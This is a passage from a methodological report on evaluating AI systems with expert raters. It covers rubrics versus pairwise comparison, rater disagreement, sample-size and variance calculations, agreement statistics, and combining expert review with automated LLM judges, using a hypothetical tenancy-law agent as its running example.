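Feng and colleagues say that rubrics are "substantially less accurate" than head-to-head comparisons, particularly in fields that require expertise. The only source they cite is *JudgmentBench*, which is about law.

For that study, Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview, from a test set owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. To get a measure of quality that didn't depend on either rating format, they had Claude Opus 4.6 do each task at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts asked for different degrees of six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs against Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs.

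| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Share of individual judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order only two thirds of the time, but the correlation could still reach 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match) because it uses their combined judgments, in which many individual errors cancel out.

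"Accuracy" here means matching the quality ranking that the researchers built into the prompts. A lawyer who preferred a "good" memo because the "excellent" one cited an invented case would be counted as wrong.

The better outputs also tended to be longer. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which they had reversed which output was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the pairwise format's advantage over chance. That advantage was 16.9 percentage points (66.9% minus 50%), so removing 66% of it leaves roughly 6 points, or a match rate of about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. But length may have raised the rubric scores too, and a longer legal analysis may be better.

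The rubrics may also have been a poor fit. When the researchers compared outputs of different quality on a single criterion, the scores were the same about three quarters of the time, so Harvey's criteria may not have covered much of what the prompts changed. Nagl adds that the rubrics had not been validated against graded answers, and that rubrics are good at recording which issues an answer covers, something that varies among real answers.

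*JudgmentBench* shows that one set of legal rubrics was worse than direct comparison at detecting differences created by prompts. It doesn't show that rubrics are worse at finding legal errors, let alone medical ones. Yang and colleagues don't endorse comparisons uncritically, and they say that rubrics can explain why one output is better.

Other evidence suggests that comparisons help experts agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings using both pairwise comparisons and scale ratings, and they agreed more in the comparisons for at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality. That result concerns artistic taste, though, and measures agreement rather than accuracy.

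Rubrics also depend on who writes them. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), different clinicians wrote rubrics for the same case, and the rubrics' rankings of ten AI outputs agreed with a median Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the experiment. Two clinicians' rubrics therefore typically put about 70% to 80% of pairs of outputs in the same order.

Even so, a rubric is better suited to the tenancy team's main decision, which is whether the agent is safe enough to release. A pairwise comparison can only show which of two answers is better, not whether either is good enough. A rubric can also show which requirement an answer failed, so another lawyer can check the verdict. If the team later has to choose between two versions that both pass, it could do so quickly with pairwise comparison.

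The lawyers should write the rubric before they see any answers, as in the staged workflow proposed for dietitians. Nagl recommends yes-or-no criteria, with separate entries for "not applicable" and "uncertain". If raters find a flaw in the rubric partway through, the team should correct it and re-mark earlier answers on the changed criterion.

Rubrics can also be added to direct comparisons. *ResearchQA* (2025) reports that this brought automated judges closer to experts' preferences, though the same may not be true of human raters.

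Scale ratings work best for matters of degree, such as how confident a tenant would feel about writing to the landlord. Describing each point on the scale in words reduces the chance that raters will use different numbers for the same judgment.

### Which disagreements to settle

Some disagreements between raters can be settled by checking a source. If two lawyers disagree about a notice period, a third can look it up in the legislation and record the reason for the final verdict. A majority vote would be riskier, because two lawyers may remember the same outdated rule. Liang and colleagues had two legal experts rate each response independently and then reviewed the disagreements. The average kappa was 0.78, which is high, but agreement on rare, hard failures can be weaker than an average over all the labels suggests.

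Other legal questions have no settled answer. Nagl explains that under German law, examiners may not mark an answer wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued. The tenancy panel could follow the same principle by letting the third lawyer record that the law is unclear. The lawyers would then judge whether the agent made this uncertainty plain to the tenant.

When raters differ because of their values or experience, the team should report the spread of their answers. Suppose 70% of tenants would feel comfortable sending the letter the agent suggests, and 30% fear that the landlord would retaliate. No lawyer can rule that the 30% are wrong, and an average comfort score would hide their fear. The report should give the share of tenants who chose each answer, both overall and for groups the team named in advance, and describe the reasons in their comments. The number of tenants needed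 depends on how much they differ and how small the groups are.

### What the DICES dataset showed

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) was an early attempt to preserve such differences on a large scale. Researchers at the time usually collected three to five ratings per conversation. Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters from three age groups and several ethnic groups, and kept the ratings of the 104 who passed the quality checks. The raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A rating counted as unsafe if any answer was yes. Just over 60% of ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

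A safety specialist also labelled each conversation, and five other specialists checked the label. This expert label differed from the majority vote on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the specialist said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened on 4%. A developer who relied on majority votes would therefore have passed that 30% against the specialists' advice.

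The public wasn't necessarily wrong. The specialists came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, and those guidelines cover matters such as promoting brands, which an ordinary person might reasonably consider harmless. A majority vote can also hide how many raters were worried. If 45 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe and 59 call it safe, the majority label is "safe".

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that their demographic groups were broad and that they couldn't fully separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes or unclear questions. Even when a developer knows the spread of ratings, it still has to decide what to do about it, such as whether to change a reply that most people accept but one group finds threatening.

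*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) uses the DICES dataset to illustrate a documentation format with a field for raters' demographics, so anyone who reuses the data can see whose judgments it contains.

### What a report must disclose

Published studies often leave out basic facts about the people who took part. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Of the 49 that included results from people, 47 gave a score, but only one stated a time limit.

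*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading AI models with this standard and found noticeable differences. Both papers mainly concern people who take the same test as a model, but readers also need this information about people who rate a model's answers.

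The tenancy team's report should include:

- the claim it tested, the version of the agent, and the date of the law the lawyers applied
- the questions, instructions and rubric for each group of raters
- how many people the team invited and how many finished, their relevant qualifications or experience, their pay, and any conflicts of interest
- what raters could see, which tools they could use, and how long they took
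- the training, the exclusion rules, and the results with and without excluded raters
- agreement before discussion, the number of verdicts that changed afterwards, and the spread of the tenants' answers

Feng et al. and Yang et al. also published their raters' individual judgments, so other researchers can repeat the analysis or try a different one. The tenancy team could do the same with the lawyers' verdicts, but it would have to edit the tenants' comments before publishing them, because the details of a dispute can identify someone even without a name.

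## How many raters and how many items are needed?

Suppose the tenancy team can afford 600 ratings, where each rating is one lawyer marking one of the agent's answers as acceptable or not. Lawyers could mark 600 answers once each, or 120 answers five times each. The better choice depends on what the team wants to learn and how many different lawyers it can find.

### Three sources of uncertainty

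If the lawyers accept 72% of the answers, a second evaluation would probably give a slightly different figure. The team might draw harder questions or recruit stricter lawyers, and the same lawyer might mark the same answer differently on another day.

The simplest case is one in which every rating comes from a different lawyer. For *N* answers with *K* ratings each:

variance of the average = item variance / *N* + within-item variance / (*N* × *K*)

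Item variance is how much the share of lawyers who would accept an answer varies from one answer to another. Within-item variance is how much ratings of the same answer differ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this formula for a model that answers each question several times, but the formula works equally well when people rate each answer several times.

Suppose the item variance is 0.04 and the within-item variance is 0.16. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the team's average, and it measures the typical distance between that average and the true one.

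- For 600 answers rated once, it is √(0.04/600 + 0.16/600) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.
- For 120 answers rated five times, it is √(0.04/120 + 0.16/600) = 0.024, or 2.4 points.

Both plans use 600 ratings, so the second term is the same and only the first grows when there are fewer answers. Even unlimited ratings of the 120 answers would reduce the error only to 1.8 points, which the team could also reach by rating 600 answers once each.

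The formula also assumes the questions are unrelated. If the team took five questions from each tenant's dispute, an agent that misunderstood the dispute might get all five wrong. Miller shows how to adjust for such groups. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one.

When the team compares two versions of the agent, it should give both the same questions and analyse the difference on each one. If the versions' scores correlate at 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison. (Miller's worked example says it falls by a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

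### Why one rating per answer is often still wrong

Nobody is going to recruit 600 tenancy lawyers. A real panel might have five, and each one's strictness then affects 120 ratings instead of one. This adds a term for rater variance, which is how much lawyers differ in their overall strictness:

extra variance = rater variance / number of raters

A rater variance of 0.01 means that lawyers' acceptance rates typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points. With five lawyers, these differences add 0.002 to the variance of the average rate, which alone gives a standard error of 4.5 points. Having the same five people mark more answers can't reduce this error.

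The table gives the total standard error in points for three ways of spending 600 ratings, with the work shared equally. (For the panels, 0.01 of the 0.16 becomes rater variance and 0.15 remains.)

| Answers × ratings each | 600 different lawyers | Panel of 20 | Panel of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 × 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 200 × 3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 120 × 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

With five lawyers, how the team divides the ratings has little effect on the error. Doubling the number of answers to 1,200 would lower the error only from 4.8 to 4.6 points, but sharing the original 600 among fifteen lawyers would lower it to 3.1.

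Real raters can differ widely. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three risk levels, and their agreement with the reference answers (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist scored AI answers lower than a resident did for accuracy, completeness and empathy.

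A careless rater can distort results even more. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used a panel of three physicians. One labelled 87.8% of responses unsafe in one set and 5.8% in another, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 items. The researchers excluded that physician's ratings of the first set. Including them could have raised the average unsafe rate by more than 25 percentage points.

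Differences in strictness matter less when the same lawyers judge two versions of the agent, since a strict lawyer marks both down. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, uses the term "relative error" for error that affects only the order of the scores. Absolute error also includes shifts that raise or lower every score. A team that will release its agent only if lawyers accept at least 70% of its answers must account for absolute error, so it needs more lawyers than a team that only wants to pick the better version.

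With only one rating per answer, the team also can't measure how much lawyers disagree. An acceptance rate of 72% could mean that all lawyers accept the same 72% of answers, or that 72% of lawyers accept each answer.

The intraclass correlation measures where between these extremes the ratings lie. For a single rating, in the simple case where each comes from a different lawyer, it is:

intraclass correlation = item variance / (item variance + within-item variance)

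Here it is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20, so only a fifth of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers. One lawyer's verdict is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer is acceptable. Averaging *K* ratings improves it according to the Spearman–Brown formula, in which *r* is the correlation for a single rating:

reliability of the average = *Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

*PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test for AI models, applies this to a collection of human drawings. Two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39, but the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84. Its target is a reliability of at least 0.75, which takes 3(1 − *r*)/*r* ratings per item, rounded up, where *r* is the correlation between two people's ratings. A correlation of 0.39 therefore requires five ratings per item. The tenancy team's 0.20 requires twelve,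 so 600 ratings would cover only 50 answers.

The number of ratings needed per item therefore depends on whether the team needs an average score across many answers or a score for each answer. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that about three ratings per image were enough for averages over many images, but a stable score for one image would ideally take five to ten.

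### The 2026 study of raters and items

Testing whether the usual three to five ratings per item are enough would mean repeating an evaluation many times with different people, which is far too expensive. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated the repeats by resampling three large sets of real ratings. They used the DICES set of chatbot conversations; a set of 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity, in batches of 20; and D3code, a set of 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness.

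Each simulation had four steps:

1. Draw items and raters at random from the real data, allowing repeats, to form the human ratings.
2. Draw a second set of ratings for the same items. This is "model A", which matches people as well as any model could.
3. Draw a third set in the same way and randomly change some of it, for instance 30%. This is "model B".
4. Score both models against the human ratings and test whether A is significantly better.

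The researchers ran this 1,000 times for each setting, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and between 1 and 100 ratings per item. They knew A was better, so a good design should detect that.

Earlier simulations had treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita and colleagues also ran versions that kept each rater's habits across items, and these gave weaker evidence. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. On the toxicity comments, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

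The table shows the smallest budget that detected a 30% change when the simulation kept track of raters or batches, and the number of ratings per item that gave the clearest result. Accuracy compares majority labels, while mean absolute error compares the share of raters who chose each label.

| Data and measure | Total ratings | Ratings per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
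| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

Pandita and colleagues recommend more ratings per item and measures that use the whole spread of opinion. A majority label hides how divided the raters were. Comparing the share of raters who chose each label keeps that information, but estimating each share well takes many ratings. In DICES, every rater rated every conversation, so more ratings per conversation also meant a larger panel, which reduces the effect of individual raters' habits.

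The advantage of mean absolute error over accuracy was larger when the difference between models was smaller. When only 20% of model B's ratings changed, accuracy on DICES could not detect the difference even with 50,000 ratings, but mean absolute error detected it with 2,500.

This does not justify showing only ten answers to 100 lawyers. Model B's mistakes were spread randomly across all the items, so any ten would include some. A real agent might fail only on questions about rental bonds, and a set of ten questions could easily include none about bonds. The simulated models also predict people's ratings, as an automated judge does, whereas the tenancy lawyers would be rating the agent's own answers.

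One rating per item was still best for accuracy on the toxicity comments, and for precision in every case where the simulation could detect a difference. These results fit the variance formula and earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), accuracy was usually most reliable with one or very few ratings per item, while measures of the full spread of ratings did better with more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that a comparison based on mean absolute error needed at least 25 ratings per item, even with 1,000 items.

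### Choosing a measure of agreement

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, works for two raters who sort outputs into categories. Other designs call for other measures.

| Measure | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Two raters use an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 |
| Intraclass correlation | Raters give numerical scores, and the team wants the reliability of one rater or of the panel's average |
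| Krippendorff's alpha | There are more than two raters, some ratings are missing, or the ratings are categories or ranks |

Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have the same basic form:

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With the usual quadratic weights, weighted kappa squares the number of steps between two ratings, so a two-step gap counts four times as much as a one-step gap. Alpha lets the researcher choose how to count disagreement. For categories, any two different labels count as complete disagreement, while for scores, larger gaps count for more. Alpha also estimates chance agreement from everyone's ratings pooled together, so each lawyer can mark a different subset of answers.

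Kappa and alpha give similar results in simple cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked the same answers as correct or incorrect, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.61 and an alpha of 0.60. When they rated the difficulty of the questions, alpha was only 0.21, so a team may need many more raters for one criterion than for another.

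The intraclass correlation has several versions, and a report should name the one it uses. "Absolute agreement" versions count differences in raters' strictness as error, while "consistency" versions ignore them. The correlation is also usually much higher for a panel's average rating than for a single rating. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) sets a good example by planning to report alpha for five reviewers, along with the intraclass correlation for one rating and for the average of five.

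### How the measure changes the picture

The OpenEvidence study shows how much the choice of agreement measure matters. Physicians' ratings were within one step of each other 74% to 77% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.09 to 0.38.

Most of the difference is due to chance. Suppose 40% of ratings on the five-step scale are "about equal", 20% are "somewhat better" for each answer, and 10% are "much better" for each. Two physicians who rated at random in these proportions would be within one step of each other 66% of the time. Agreement of 75% is only about a quarter of the way from 66% to 100%.

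These figures are also less certain than 1,156 comparisons might suggest. Each question had only 1.9 ratings on average, often for different pairs of systems. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that only about 100 pairs of ratings were comparable.

The large panel did help with the main result. Feng and colleagues calculated the margin of error for OpenEvidence's accuracy lead in two ways, by resampling questions and by resampling physicians, and got almost the same interval of about 18 to 31 points. The main analysis, which showed physicians only the text of the answers, had 100 raters, so no one person's habits could affect the average much. (The averages for some other systems shifted between the two analyses, which resampling alone shouldn't cause, so the analyses may have used different subsets of the ratings.)

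Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement can also hide a consistent bias. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) calls the agreement between its automated judges and clinicians strong because 79% to 93% of scores were within one point. On clinical safety, though, the judges scored almost one point lower than the clinicians on average.

A low coefficient can also mislead. In *DischargeBench* (2026), one physician gave 42 of 45 conversations the top score for clarity, and another tended to score about a point lower. The two agreed that the conversations were good but could not reliably rank them. When scores vary so little, a measure based on ranking will be low however careful the raters are. Kappa also tends to be low when one verdict dominates. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two sets of questions each had about 75% agreement, but kappa was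 0.60 for one and 0.34 for the other, where nearly three quarters of the answers were "False".

A judge's agreement rate also depends on whether it has to match any one expert or the majority. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51%.

Small samples make all these measures unreliable. Chi and colleagues had two trained annotators code 60 replies, and the 95% interval for their kappa of 0.40 on endorsement ran from 0.04 to 0.64. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports intraclass correlations between −0.13 and 0.13 for 12 dialogues with two raters each. It attributes these low values to the subjectivity of judging language, which may be correct, but 12 dialogues are too few to establish that.

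More items usually help. AgreeStat's *ICC under the Mixed Factorial Design* advises that using more than five raters makes a reliability estimate only marginally more precise. This advice is about measuring agreement, and a team that wants an accurate average score may still need far more than five raters.

### Planning from a pilot

The tenancy team won't know its variances in advance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot to estimate them, then calculating the error that larger designs would have. The paper is about automated ratings, but researchers have long planned human evaluations this way.

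Six lawyers could each mark the same 20 answers, which would use 120 of the 600 ratings. Their marks would give rough estimates of how much the answers differ, how much the lawyers differ in strictness and how often they disagree about a particular answer. Six people are too few to estimate the rater variance precisely, so the team should plan for a value somewhat higher than its estimate.

The team could then use the other 480 ratings on new answers, one each, shared among as many lawyers as it can recruit. Covering many answers is especially useful for finding rare, serious failures. If lawyers found none in 120 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, while finding none in 480 would put it below about 0.6%, provided that the lawyers recognised every failure they saw. Because one lawyer can miss a failure, a second lawyer should check a random sample of the accepted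 answers, as well as every rejected answer.

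## How can scarce expert time be combined with automated judging?

If each answer takes a lawyer ten minutes, the tenancy team's 600 ratings will take 100 hours, and every new version of the agent will require more of the lawyers' time. An automated judge could mark the same answers for a few dollars, but its marks may differ from the lawyers'. The team could have lawyers write criteria for the judge to apply, or use the judge to select answers for the lawyers to read. It could also have lawyers rate a random sample and use their ratings to correct the judge's average.

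### What experts and judges cost

Published rates for medical experts vary widely. According to *Metric Match* (2026), labelling by an expert oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour. In *ProMedical* (2026), licensed physicians were paid $4 for each comparison of two answers, which took about half an hour, or about $8 an hour. At the rates that Yang and colleagues used to value their lawyers' time, each of the study's 3,069 judgments cost roughly $16.

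Experts are also slow. *Artificial Authority*, a review of automated judges in healthcare, cites a study by Croxford and colleagues in which physicians took around 10 minutes to evaluate a summary of a patient's records, while the automated judge took 22 seconds. Recruiting experts takes time too, since most invitations may go unanswered, as in the OpenEvidence study.

Repetition pushes the cost up fastest. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, plan to test whether language models treat Iraq's regional and religious groups alike. Each model will answer every question three times in each of two runs, which makes six responses per question. People will code all the responses to 45 questions about documented events, and samples of the responses to 25 questions that test for refusals and 30 that compare the treatment of groups. The cost follows directly:

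- 100 questions × 6 responses = 600 responses per model
- 600 responses × 12 models × 2 raters = 14,400 judgments
- 14,400 judgments at 25 an hour = 576 hours

At $125 an hour, the lower of the two rates in the lawyers' study, that would come to $72,000, not including the cost of recruiting the raters, training them or settling their disagreements. Alseelawi and Aljumaily could cut the time to about 360 hours by repeating some questions less often, checking a smaller sample and testing ten models. These are planned hours, because they have not yet run any models.

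Automated judging costs far less than expert time. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) had two older Claude models judge the results of 60,000 shopping searches. The larger model cost $946, or about 1.6 cents per search, and the smaller one cost $79. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) report that about 80 hours of physicians' time for a Japanese medical benchmark cost 860,000 yen (several thousand dollars), while one of the automated graders cost $28.70. But these costs cover different work, because the grader could only apply criteria that physicians had already checked.

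### Experts write the criteria and a model applies them

Once experts have written a rubric, an automated judge can apply it to any number of outputs. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on rubrics for notes that an AI system writes from recordings of medical appointments. Each rubric cost about $29.50. The researchers, several of whom work for the company that makes the system, then scored seven versions of it without asking the clinicians to grade anything again.

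Researchers kept a clinician's rubric only if the automated judge could use it to reproduce that clinician's opinion of the notes. The clinician first picked the best and worst of several notes, and the judge then used the rubric to score both three times. The rubric passed if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians wrote passed, so usable rubrics are hard to write.

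A language model could write a rubric for about 2 cents. On later versions of the system, note rankings from the model's rubrics matched those from a clinician's rubric about as closely as rankings from two clinicians' rubrics matched each other. By then, though, the median score had risen from 84% to about 95%, so the notes differed little in quality. The researchers attribute the result partly to this ceiling and partly to better rubrics. Reused rubrics therefore need harder criteria as the system improves.

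### HealthBench

The best-known rubric test in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used it to test the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, and they give two examples of criteria. An answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a script calculates:

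score = points for all criteria met / maximum possible positive points

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data, which contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians said "met" 77% of the time, but a grader that always said "met" would score only about 0.44. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.681 for physicians against each other.

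GPT-4.1 applied these criteria about as well as another physician would. But the check used only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so it provides little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands that were each written for a single case. It also doesn't test whether a rubric covers everything important.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that coverage by taking a model's answers to HealthBench questions and having another model insert one medical error, such as a wrong dose, into each. In the paper's opening example, a dose a hundred times too high leaves the score almost unchanged. Across HealthBench, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the one with the error. With a win for the original counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, the average was 0.599, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

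Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of answers, and in about 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers strongly agreed that these errors mattered. A physician who writes a rubric can require an answer to mention paracetamol, but can't list every wrong dose that might appear.

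Farrow and colleagues also tried a judge that searched for evidence on each claim. On 380 pairs that had tied under the rubric, it flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals, so some of those flags may have been right.

How physicians word and weight their criteria also affects scores. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no explicit medical evidence for its criteria or their weights. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined a related test, HealthBench Professional, in which some criteria award full points for "at least one of" several things. If a 6-point criterion of this kind lists three things, an answer that includes only one gets all 6 points, but it would get only 2 if the criterion were split into three worth 2 points each.

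Splitting all the combined criteria, including those that required "all of" a list, lowered six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader. The models' ranking stayed the same, so the wording matters mainly when a system has to reach a fixed score. The original wording may be right, because a physician who writes "at least one of" may intend one item to be enough.

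Experts can save time by adapting an existing rubric, but translating it isn't enough. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, where emergency numbers, screening programmes and the ingredients of cough syrup differ. On the criteria they had changed, grading with a plain translation instead of the adapted version changed 17.7% of the verdicts, while repeating the same grading changed only 7.3%.

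GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese criteria with web search. Specialists accepted its draft for 81% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians reviewed each item without knowing where it came from. They flagged 5% of the accepted drafts, compared with 14% of the criteria that specialists had left as plain translations. Reviewing drafts is a good use of a specialist's time, though specialists may overlook what a draft leaves out.

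### Distilling expert judgment

Experts often notice faults that they would not think to list in advance. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges, tries to turn this knowledge into instructions:

1. Interviewers show senior experts real AI outputs and ask what they noticed, what they compared it with and what would have changed their minds.
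2. A small team looks for patterns in the interviews and writes them up as standards, each with a rating scale.
3. Other experts independently apply the standards to a set of outputs. If they keep disagreeing about a standard, the team rewrites it. A senior expert settles individual disagreements.
4. Engineers adjust the judge until it reproduces the experts' labels, without changing the standards any further. They then test it on outputs they had held back.

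The company tried this on AI answers about the news. Two experts sorted the cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. They also decided whether each answer was politically neutral, with an alpha of 0.72. The judge's F1 against the experts' final labels was 0.81 for source type and 0.86 for neutrality. We can't tell from these figures whether the judge agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 doesn't.

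Goldfarb and colleagues also compared this judge with two that AI coding agents had built from a short description of the task. For spotting problematic sources, kappa with the experts was 0.79 for the expert-guided judge and 0.03 and 0.30 for the other two. The researchers conclude that prompt engineering can't replace expert reasoning. But the experts had their own definition of a problematic source, which included any commercial or informal one, and the coding agents had neither that definition nor any labelled examples. The comparison shows that a judge does better when it is given the experts' standard, but not that hundreds of hours of interviews work better than a page of clear definitions.

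Even the expert-guided judge's scores for whole answers correlated with the experts' scores at only 0.37. Forum AI has not yet reported results for factual accuracy, which a tenancy team would care about most and which Goldfarb and colleagues expect to be harder.

### Judges screen and experts review the doubtful cases

An automated judge can also read every output and send experts only those that look doubtful or dangerous. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of patients' questions about surgery, suggests that judges could help prioritise cases for physicians in this way.

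Experts can save a lot of time by reviewing only the answers that an automated judge flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, and the judge flags 80% of the dangerous answers and 5% of the others. Experts then review 160 dangerous answers and 490 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, these 650 reviews take about 108 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for reviewing every answer. But no expert reads the 9,350 unflagged answers, 40 of which are dangerous.

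Some developers send experts the outputs on which the automated judge is least confident. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a study by Ahmed and colleagues that used models' confidence to decide which items people labelled. The study found that models could replace 9% to 33% of manual labelling in software engineering without a statistically significant change in agreement. That is a modest saving, and average agreement wouldn't reveal a few dangerous misses.

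A judge can also be confident and wrong. Escalating only the items on which several judges disagree won't catch an error they all make, as Kohli's nine judges sometimes did. In Farrow and colleagues' study, an answer with a dangerous dose often kept its good score, so it would never reach a physician.

It is also hard to predict which cases experts would find doubtful. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict from the text which HealthBench cases physicians would disagree about. Simple features such as length gave an AUC of 0.58, where AUC is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen disputed case above an undisputed one, and guessing gives 0.5. A more sophisticated representation of the text did no better than guessing.

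One precaution is to have experts read every answer on certain topics, whatever the judge's verdict. The tenancy team could have a lawyer read every answer that gives a deadline for responding to an eviction notice. It should also have lawyers check a random sample of the answers the judge passed. In the example above, a random sample of 200 from the 9,350 unread answers would have about a 42% chance of containing none of the 40 dangerous ones. If the lawyers found none, the true number could still be as high as about 140. A sample of this size can't show that a screen is safe, though it can reveal a very poor one.

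If the lawyers review only flagged answers, they will know the judge's verdict before they give their own, so the team should mix in some answers that the judge passed.

### Correcting the judge's average

When a developer only needs to know how good a system is on average, experts can rate a random sample and use it to measure the judge's bias. This method is called prediction-powered inference:

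corrected average = judge's average on all outputs + average of (expert − judge) on the sample

Suppose an automated judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. Experts rate 200 of them, chosen at random, and pass 70%, while the judge passes 79% of the same 200. The judge is 9 points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected pass rate is 80 − 9 = 71%.

If the sample is random, the judge's error on it is, on average, the same as its error on all the outputs. The method therefore works even if the judge is biased for unknown reasons. But it corrects only the average, and can't show which of the 8,000 passed outputs should have failed.

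How much the judge helps depends on how well its verdicts track the experts'. Suppose they agree on 160 of the 200 outputs:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 129 | 11 | 140 |
| Experts fail | 29 | 31 | 60 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but chance alone would produce about 62%, and the correlation between the two sets of verdicts is only about 0.49. The simple correction relies too heavily on a judge like this. A weighted version lets the developer choose how much to use it:

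corrected average = experts' average on the sample + *w* × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

Setting *w* = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting *w* = 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. The best weight here is about 0.55, which gives 70% + 0.55 × (80% − 79%), or about 70.6%.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
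| Experts' 200 ratings alone | 70.0% | 3.2 | 200 |
| Simple correction | 71.0% | 3.1 | 218 |
| Best-weighted correction | 70.6% | 2.8 | 262 |

With unlimited judge ratings, the weighted version would make the 200 expert ratings worth about 264, hardly more than with 10,000.

### Why the saving depends on the squared correlation

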